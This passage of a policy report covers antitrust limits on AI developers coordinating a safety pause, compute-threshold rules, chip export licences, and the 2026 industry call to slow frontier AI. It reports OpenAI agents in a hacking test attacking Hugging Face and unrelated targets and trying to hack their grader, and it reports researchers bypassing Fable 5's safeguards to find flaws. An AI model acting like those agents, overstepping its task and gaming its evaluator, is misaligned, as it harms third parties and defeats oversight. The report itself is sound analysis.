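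The exception's fourth condition, that some competition must remain, would still conflict with the aim of slowing the race. Hua and Belfield call this a "catch-22" and recommend a compromise in which enough companies join to reduce the pressure but some viable competitors stay out. It isn't clear that such a middle ground exists, because in Armstrong's model a single close rival is enough to make a team cut its precautions.

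### The open letter of March 2023

The first widely noticed call for an actual halt came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank outside the industry that is concerned with extreme risks from technology. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that this did not mean halting all AI research or the use of products already on sale.

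More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Felstead reports that no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. In terms of the earlier example, the letter did not change what a company would earn by rushing and gave it little reason to think its rivals would be careful.

Setting the limit at GPT-4 would also have affected companies unequally. OpenAI would have had to stop at once, while developers with weaker models could have kept training until they caught up. A six-month pause might have slowed development of the best models and narrowed OpenAI's lead.

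Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) in September that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies. He said their executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". He did not blame competition law. When the six months ran out, the institute called for regulation, judging by the title of its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

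### A pause triggered by a failed test

Later in 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more detailed scheme, which they called coordinated pausing. Developers would stop when a test found something dangerous, rather than on a date that campaigners had chosen. Felstead summarises the scheme in five steps:

1. Evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and adjusting it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research.
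3. Other developers receive notice of the failure. They too stop developing and releasing similar models, and hold back related research.
4. The developers investigate the dangerous ability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Unlike the letter, the scheme specifies what should start and end a pause. Like the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments, it bases the restriction on evidence. It relies heavily on the tests, because a pause will not start if the evaluators miss a danger. Somebody must also decide which other models are "similar", and a wrong decision could cost a company months of sales.

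Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a joint pause. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they sign an agreement with one another. In the third, each makes a separate contract with the same auditor. In the fourth, the law requires them to pause.

### One pause in four legal forms

Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, make nearly all of the most capable models sold in the United States. They agree by contract that if any of their models fails an independent test for the ability to help make biological weapons, all four will stop training and releasing similar models for six months. In March, A's newest model fails. B had planned to release a similar model in May and must now wait until September.

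The second version of the scheme, a signed **pausing agreement**, is the riskiest. If B's customers sue under Section 1, they can prove the agreement by producing the contract, and the restraint by showing that B would otherwise have released its model in May. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would call this an output restriction and apply the per se rule, in which case the judge would not consider how dangerous A's model was.

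If the court applied the rule of reason instead, the developers could not defend the pause just by saying that it protected the public, given the 1978 ruling against the engineers. They would also have to explain why B had to stop before anyone had tested B's own model. The customers could argue that testing the model immediately, and letting B release it if it passed, would have protected the public with less harm to competition.

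The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which encourages joint research, would probably not help. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research that companies carry out under a contract, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks the act would cover many forms of joint safety testing. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a member's products. A and B could therefore design the weapons test together under the act's protection, but would probably lose that protection if they agreed to withhold the models that failed.

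Suppose instead that each of the four developers signs a contract only with a shared auditor, who tells the other three to stop if developer A's model fails. The developers could say they had no agreement with one another, but B would be unlikely to promise to stop when A's model failed unless it expected A to make the same promise. A plaintiff would argue that the four contracts make sense only as parts of one plan.

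Felstead suggests that the auditor might be able to act as a standard-setting body, since the same research statute guarantees that organisations that develop standards are judged under the rule of reason. This argument looks stronger for the test than for the order to B. A standard normally sets out what a product must achieve, whereas this order would keep B's model off the market because of a fault in A's.

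The developers could reduce the risk by dropping the third step, so that each stopped only when its own model failed. B could then release its model in May if it passed the test. The agreement would be a common safety standard rather than a coordinated pause. It would also do little about the race, since A would fall behind whenever it found a problem.

Under **voluntary pausing**, the developers sign no agreement. A publishes the test result and stops, and B, C and D each decide what to do. To keep those decisions independent, A should announce the result publicly and avoid private calls to its rivals about when they plan to release their models. Sharing release dates can help competitors coordinate even without a formal agreement.

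Suppose B and C stop but D does not, and D releases its model in June. B and C have no contract requiring D to stop, and their customers are leaving, so they resume work in July. The pause has lasted about four months for A, B and C and has not affected D.

If Congress had required developers by law to stop after a failed test, all four companies could have obeyed without violating Section 1. The requirement could also have bound a fifth company that had refused to join the pact.

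### Why a stronger pact is easier to attack

In the example, the pausing agreement holds because D would be breaking a contract if it released its model in June. The others could demand the agreed penalty, and inspectors could check whether D was still training. Each feature that keeps D in line would also be useful to a plaintiff:

| Feature | How it helps the pause | What a plaintiff could prove with it |
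|---|---|---|
| Commitment | D loses money if it breaks its promise | The developers had an agreement, and its terms |
| Notification | B, C and D know when to stop | They stopped because of a message about a rival, not for reasons of their own |
| Verification | Each can see that the others have stopped | How much work stopped, and for how long |
| Penalties | Cheating becomes less profitable | The developers were not free to decide for themselves |

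The light-bulb cartel used the same tools, with a laboratory in Switzerland and a table of fines. A judge would see that the developers had a better motive, but might also recognize their methods from earlier cartels.

A looser pact could reduce the legal risk, but it would give developers less reason to trust one another. With the earlier figures, even an 80 percent chance that a rival will be careful is not enough once the penalty is gone. Keeping the pact secret would not help either, because it would look worse in court, and the public and outside experts could not check whether it was working.

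### The cooperation that went ahead

Developers did cooperate in ways that left each free to release what it liked. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which they work together on safety. Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which leaves out xAI and all Chinese developers. The forum supports a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement for members to share information voluntarily. It has published few details of the agreement, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much the members tell one another.

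In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, each using its own internal evaluations. This resembled the first step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but neither company promised to stop if its model failed. They tested only models that were already public, so the tests could not have prevented the release of a dangerous model. In a later article Felstead suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. Another possible reason is that an unreleased model is a valuable trade secret, which neither company would want its closest rival to study.

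### The withdrawal of the American guidelines

In 2024 Anthropic told a US government agency that regulators should explain what kinds of safety coordination antitrust law allows. The same year, Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* urged the Justice Department and the FTC to clarify how they would treat collaboration on AI safety.

In December 2024 the two agencies instead withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who later became its chair, voted against the withdrawal. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complains that the agencies offered nothing in their place. The agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines in 2026.

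The old guidelines had two "safety zones" in which the agencies presumed a collaboration was lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20 percent. The other covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Our four developers would not have qualified for either, because they made nearly all the leading models. Under the guidelines, the agencies would also apply the rule of reason to restrictions that were reasonably necessary to a productive joint project, but a pause alone would not be such a project because the companies would not be producing anything together.

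The withdrawal therefore probably made little difference to whether a pause was legal, but it mattered more for smaller projects. Felstead doubts that the safety zones would have helped frontier developers much. But if OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted to research safety together, they could at least have argued that Google, Meta and xAI were doing enough safety research of their own to satisfy the second test.

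No one knows how much cooperation the uncertainty prevented. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the main harm lies in projects that companies narrow, delay or abandon, which rarely leave a public record. Developers could have described a specific plan to the Justice Department and asked whether it intended to sue, but none appeared to have done so when Felstead wrote his 2025 paper. He suggests they may have feared that the department would refuse to answer and leave them more exposed. They may also have had no plan they wanted to carry out.

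## How safety rules, licences and antitrust cases shape who leads in AI, 2022 to 2026

Governments began writing rules for AI developers while the developers were still wondering what they could lawfully agree among themselves. The United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in 2022. The European Union and California later passed laws on the most capable models, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Meanwhile, competition authorities investigated whether a few large companies already had too much control over the industry. Any of these measures might protect the public, protect some companies from their competitors, or both.

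### A test for telling safety rules from market restrictions

The United States once had separate agencies for airline competition and aviation safety. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. The FAA certifies that aircraft are safe, whoever builds them. Congress began dismantling the board's controls in 1978 and closed it a few years later, but kept the FAA. New airlines entered the market, average fares fell after adjusting for inflation, and flying continued to get safer.

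Five questions help to tell the two kinds of rule apart:

1. Does the rule respond to a specific hazard, and does it apply wherever that hazard exists?
2. Can any company qualify by meeting a standard that it can read in advance?
3. Who sets the standard, and do they gain if a competitor fails it?
4. Does the restriction end once a company has dealt with the hazard?
5. Would a less restrictive rule protect people equally well?

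The Civil Aeronautics Board did badly on most of these questions. It could refuse a route to an airline with perfectly safe aircraft, and nothing the airline did to its aircraft would change that decision. Few rules for AI are so clear-cut, and several do well on some questions and badly on others.

### Why a company might ask for regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, a problem economists call regulatory capture. A rule that keeps out newcomers may be worth millions of dollars to each existing company, which will pay lobbyists to get it. Each customer loses only a few dollars and has little reason to fight back. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines (major long-distance carriers) to start up since 1938.

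Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. Suppose a rule adds $1 a month to a large developer's cost of serving each customer and $4 to a small developer's. The small developer raises its price, which lets the large one charge $2 more without losing customers and earn an extra $1 a month from each. The large developer doesn't have to drive anyone out of business or take the losses of a price war.

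In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that a government agency should license powerful AI models. Two months later *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), whose writers included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, described two possible licences. A developer would need a deployment licence to release a model widely. It might also need a development licence before training one, with conditions such as protecting the model from theft. The paper limited licensing to activities with a risk of large-scale harm that other rules could not handle, and warned that licensing the models of 2023 might be too great a burden.

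*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) objects that licensing would create an "insurmountable market-entry barrier" for many newcomers, because a product is unlawful until its developer proves that it should be allowed. That seems too strong as a general claim, since small biotechnology companies do get FDA approval for their drugs. But large companies can have an advantage even if nobody has captured the regulator. *Certified Safe* (2024) points out that companies with many products are likely to get faster approval and to need less evidence. An official who has already reviewed three of a company's models knows its methods, so the company has less to explain than a newcomer does.

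A company can benefit from a rule that the public also needs, so Altman's commercial interest in licences does not show that they are a bad idea. The details of a proposal, especially who has to pay for it, are better evidence of its merits than the proposer's motives.

### What a fixed cost does to small and large developers

Suppose a law requires outside testing that costs each developer $20 million a year, regardless of size. A small developer has annual revenue of $100 million and a large one has $20 billion. Both keep 15 percent of revenue as profit before paying for the tests.

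| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before testing | $15 million | $3 billion |
| Profit if the law covers everyone | Loss of $5 million | $2.98 billion |
| Profit if the law covers only revenue above $500 million | $15 million | $2.98 billion |

The threshold exempts the small developer from the law's costs, which would otherwise take 20 percent of its revenue, compared with 0.1 percent of the large developer's. If it had to pay them, the small developer would have to raise more money, sell itself or close.

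However, a size threshold can discourage growth. A company whose revenue grows from $495 million to $505 million takes in another $10 million but then owes $20 million for testing, so it may prefer to stay small. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. If a developer below the threshold trains a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the rule doesn't require anyone to test it.

The government could instead test every dangerous model and charge each developer 0.1 percent of its revenue. The large developer would still pay $20 million, but the small one would pay $100,000. This would remove most of the unfairness in cost, but the delay would be as unfair as before, because a two-month wait hurts a company that depends on one model more than a company with other products to sell.

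### Compute thresholds in Europe and California

Lawmakers have mostly decided which models to regulate by the amount of computing power used to train them. They count floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. A common approximation is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

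*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares several thresholds for deciding which models a rule covers. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, while President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10^26. The Llama model would therefore meet the EU threshold but would have fallen below the American one. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a training cost of $100 million.

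Under the AI Act, a developer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report major incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025. A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the European Commission can extend the duties to smaller models that are dangerous. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the part on safety.

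The European rule does fairly well on the five questions. It names a hazard, any company can comply, and public officials have the final decision. *Regulating Chatbot Output* cites the competition scholar Thibault Schrepel's argument that the Act still burdens some companies more than others and makes the market harder to enter. How much harder depends on what 10^25 FLOP costs. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice would need about 7 million hours to do that much computing, which costs $14 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and if the price of computing halves every two years, the same training will cost $3.5 million four years later.

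*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the usual answer of raising the computing-power threshold over time so that it still covers only a few companies. But better training methods may also let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power. Regulators would then need to lower the threshold for safety, even though fairness to small companies would require raising it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do. That would avoid the conflict, but capabilities are harder to measure than computing power.

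California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic endorsed the law and praised its exemptions for smaller companies, but warned that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

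None of the three state laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so they probably slow development very little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the stricter state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched what the industry already did had become law. Such a law costs the leading companies almost nothing extra because they have already written their safety plans, but a competitor that reaches the threshold without a plan has to write one. This is an example of what Salop and Scheffman described, though a small one, because publishing a safety plan is cheap for a company with $500 million in revenue.

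### Anthropic's proposal for aviation-style testing

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that publishing plans was no longer enough and that AI regulation should resemble the FAA's regulation of aviation. An approved outside organisation would test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a model's release. To prevent favouritism, officials could use this power only for those four risks.

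Anthropic's framework would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Fines would rise with worldwide revenue and repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance.

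That accusation doesn't fit the size thresholds, which would exempt start-ups and put the whole burden on Anthropic and its largest competitors. It is more plausible among those competitors, because Anthropic already tests its models for most of these dangers and a company that has invested less in testing would have to change more. Testing for automated research raises a different problem. Being very good at AI research makes a model dangerous, but it also makes it one of the most valuable products a developer could own. A regulator that blocked one company's model and approved another's could decide which of them led the industry.

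The FAA itself shows how outside testing can go wrong. It let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Amodei would let private organisations test models if the government authorised and inspected the testers. But if developers choose and pay their testers, a tester that fails too many models may lose customers.

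An American law that blocked releases would also face a constitutional challenge. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers the model learns in training. The paper still classifies limits on publishing a model or selling access to it as prior restraints. These are orders that stop speech before it happens, and American courts rarely allow them.

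Some members of Congress have taken up parts of the idea. In July 2026 a bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk assessments and independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would override state AI laws and let the government block models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

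### The voluntary framework

President Trump had already set up a form of review without Congress through an executive order of 2 June 2026, which asks developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. According to Tom's Hardware, access can last up to 30 days before wider release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Three agencies, including the National Security Agency, would write a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models the framework covers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

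Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". Just Security argued that the president could not have created a compulsory system without authority from an existing or new statute. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) described the classified test as promising because it would measure a dangerous ability directly, whereas a compute threshold only estimates it.

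The framework therefore does well on the first of the five questions but fails the second. The administration finished it by 1 August and showed it to a selected group of companies that generally did not include smaller and open-source developers, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Small developers that haven't seen the framework can't design models to meet it and may not know whether it covers their models, while their largest competitors have had months to prepare.

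### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity organisations. Three days later the Commerce Department used its export powers to forbid access by any foreign national, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer, and later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown the same night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Some accounts say the government withdrew Fable 5 from the market, which is nearly right, although its order barred only foreign nationals.

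The government's letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government has not published evidence against its findings.

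Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. InfoQ (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had said he hoped the company would fix the problem and return the model to general release. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the models no longer needed an export licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Customers regained access the next day.

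The restriction ended after Anthropic had dealt with the reported hazard. But it applied only to Anthropic's models, although other companies' models could apparently do the same thing, and Anthropic had no published standard to meet. The government could also have let Anthropic keep selling the model for a week while it installed the filter. Amazon's role was awkward because it sells its own AI models and is also one of Anthropic's largest investors. There is no sign that Amazon acted to hurt a competitor, but such suspicions are hard to dispel without a public standard.

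The government next asked OpenAI to limit a release, and on 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration approved a wider launch in July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress. The centre, a left-leaning think tank, argues that no developer can treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank FAI, had reached a similar conclusion in June. The order itself created no licences, as Just Security said, but the export laws gave the government another way to stop a release.

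Both think tanks argue persuasively that developers are under pressure. The Center for American Progress also worries about who would apply that pressure, because the Defense Department had spent months in court with Anthropic over the department's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. A president could, in principle, delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. The centre does not show that this has happened, and the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI both ended within weeks.

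Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "almost complete moratorium on new releases" in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The moratorium limited what customers could use but did not require the companies to stop training. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that it could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. A few weeks is probably too short for the companies to lose many customers permanently, but a business in Germany or India now has a reason to keep a Chinese model as a backup.

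### Export licences for AI chips

The United States has limited China's access to AI chips for much longer. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the Commerce Department to export the most powerful ones to China, and for years the department normally refused to grant one. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including Nvidia's best chips, which come from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company.

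Since 2023 the main limit has depended on a chip's total processing performance, which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, for Chinese customers.

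American policy has since wavered. In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20 too. In July it said it would grant them, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory, if the government received 25 percent. A January 2026 rule allowed the Commerce Department to approve such sales case by case and capped them at half the number of chips sold in the United States.

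These licences are a market-restricting measure. The government cites the hazard of military use, which is real, but a Chinese developer can't qualify for the chips by proving that its models meet a safety standard. And if the chips are too dangerous to sell, it is hard to see how a 25 percent payment makes them less dangerous. Supporters could reply that the licences are meant to keep China behind, which no safety standard would do.

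It is harder to tell whether the licences have kept China behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. But Stanford University's *AI Index* reported that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025 on a website where users compare chatbots' answers. Those users mostly ask everyday questions, which may not reveal differences on difficult work.

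Neither figure shows what would have happened without the licences. Amodei calls them a major contributor to the American lead, but he wants tighter controls and runs a company that competes with Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has less reason to exaggerate their effect. He said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version with slower connections between chips that was legal to export until October 2023. The model's success is therefore better evidence of a gap in the first rules than of how chip controls work in general.

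Chinese developers have also obtained banned chips from smugglers. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Smugglers charge more than Nvidia and provide no repairs, so the controls still raise costs for Chinese developers.

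Developers can also narrow the gap without more chips by training their models on the answers of better ones, a method called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. China may therefore be further behind in computing power than in the quality of its models.

Chip controls do little to slow the leaders. Factories can make only so many advanced chips, and those that Nvidia can't sell to China are available to American developers, who may train larger models sooner. The controls could make a pause easier by holding back foreign rivals, because a company seven months ahead of them can stop for three months and still be ahead. But the controls also push China to build its own chip industry, and once it has one, Washington will have much less influence over how fast Chinese developers move.

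### Investigations of cloud partnerships

American and British competition authorities worried about concentration in their own markets. Training a frontier model requires enormous data centres, and most of the companies that rent them out also develop AI. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total. In return they received shares of revenue or profit, some rights to be consulted, and promises that the developers would spend much of the money on their partners' cloud services.

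The staff warned that other developers might struggle to get computing power and skilled engineers, that OpenAI and Anthropic might find it expensive to change suppliers, and that the cloud companies might learn confidential details about a developer that competed with them. The staff did not use the study to accuse anyone of breaking the law or to recommend a lawsuit.

The partnerships loosened anyway. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement to end Microsoft's first right to supply OpenAI's computing power, though OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's services. The next month Microsoft announced that it would invest in Anthropic. Pressure from regulators may have contributed, but OpenAI also needed more computing power than one supplier could provide.

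Britain's CMA began looking at Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023. It could investigate the partnership as a merger only if Microsoft had gained a new level of control. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019 but still did not control it, and closed the case. It said this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. The CMA also decided that it could not investigate Amazon's or Google's partnership with Anthropic under the merger rules. In 2024 it did treat Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff at Inflection, a smaller AI developer, as a merger, but allowed it.

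### The Google search case

The only court order in this period that directly affected AI competition came from a case about search engines. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default on phones and browsers. By the time he decided on remedies in September 2025, many people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google.

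Mehta therefore extended the remedies to generative AI. Google may not make exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini chatbot. It must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. A chatbot answers questions about recent events better if it can find the right web pages, and Google had refused OpenAI's request for access to search results. In December 2025 Mehta limited Google's default agreements for search and AI apps to one year.

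The judge refused the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and let Google keep paying for non-exclusive placement. He reasoned that AI companies had given Google its first serious competition in years, so the court should be cautious about interfering. The government had also wanted Google to sell its stake in Anthropic, but dropped the idea after Anthropic objected that it would lose an important source of money. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states appealed the next month.

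### Whether more competitors would speed up the frontier

The Google order makes it easier for other companies to reach customers, but it doesn't give them the billions of dollars' worth of chips needed to train a frontier model. It will therefore most likely help developers that already have strong models, such as OpenAI. They could earn more from those models and spend the money on training, which would speed up frontier development somewhat even if no new competitor appeared.

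Action against the cloud partnerships could reduce competition, even if enforcers want to increase it. Anthropic became a serious competitor to OpenAI and Google with money and computing power from Amazon and from Google itself. If regulators had blocked those investments in 2023, they would have prevented two large companies from gaining influence over a smaller one, but there might have been one fewer developer at the frontier. People who want AI to slow down might have welcomed that loss.

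In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, more teams usually mean a higher risk of disaster. The same is plausible outside the model, because each extra competitor makes it less likely that a careful developer will win.

In the same model, a team takes more precautions if it minds less about losing, so the partnerships that worried the FTC might make AI companies more careful. Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, so it would gain something if Anthropic beat it. Competition lawyers dislike such holdings because a company that profits from its rival's success has less incentive to compete. But a 14 percent stake is probably too small to change how hard Google works on its own models.

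### Whether concentration makes a pause easier

A pause, like the carmakers' agreements, is easier to arrange among a few companies. Three developers form three pairs that must trust each other, while ten form 45. Inspectors would also have fewer data centres to visit, and a government that wanted a halt would have fewer companies to deal with. In June 2026 a single letter was enough to withdraw one of the world's most capable models from all customers.

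The same letter shows the danger of having a handful of companies supply nearly all the best models: whoever can command those companies can decide who gets to use them. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who secretly lets one political party use a new model before an election and denies it to the other. That would be much harder with twenty independent developers.

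Concentration could also make a pause last longer than it should. Suppose three companies stop developing new models for a year and the government bars anyone else from starting. The three can keep selling their existing models without fear of a better one, like the secure monopolist in Arrow's account. When the year ends, they have the money to lobby for an extension and a financial reason to want one, and they employ many of the experts who would advise on whether the danger has passed. Customers would pay more for older models, but each would lose too little to mount a campaign, the imbalance Stigler described.

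## The 2026 call for a slowdown and the lawsuit it brought

Until 2026, most calls for a halt came from campaigners and researchers. That summer, the frontier AI companies began asking for a slowdown. On 12 September, the leaders of four of them publicly endorsed the same plan, and six days later some of their customers sued.

### From an essay to a plan

By late June the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, had published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The institute did not think AI had reached that point, but it was alarmed by how much AI was already speeding up AI development. Felstead reports that the essay closed by raising the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify.

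In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. They attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them.

On 28 July, senior employees of several leading developers released a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Competitors may lawfully make such a request to a government together.

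Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him that a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could cause a catastrophe. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

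Amodei was proposing a slowdown, not a pause. Companies would go on training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did.
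2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

He thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

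Amodei expected the second step to raise legal problems. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated between the companies, or at least made their discussions possible. The government would not have to take part, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes the passage.

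His rivals answered the same day. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, reports the plaintiffs' account of the sequence. Within about an hour, Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, reposted the proposal with the words "Dario is right." Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would take the first step and wrote that he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier.

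On 14 September Altman added that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting work. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### Buist v. Anthropic

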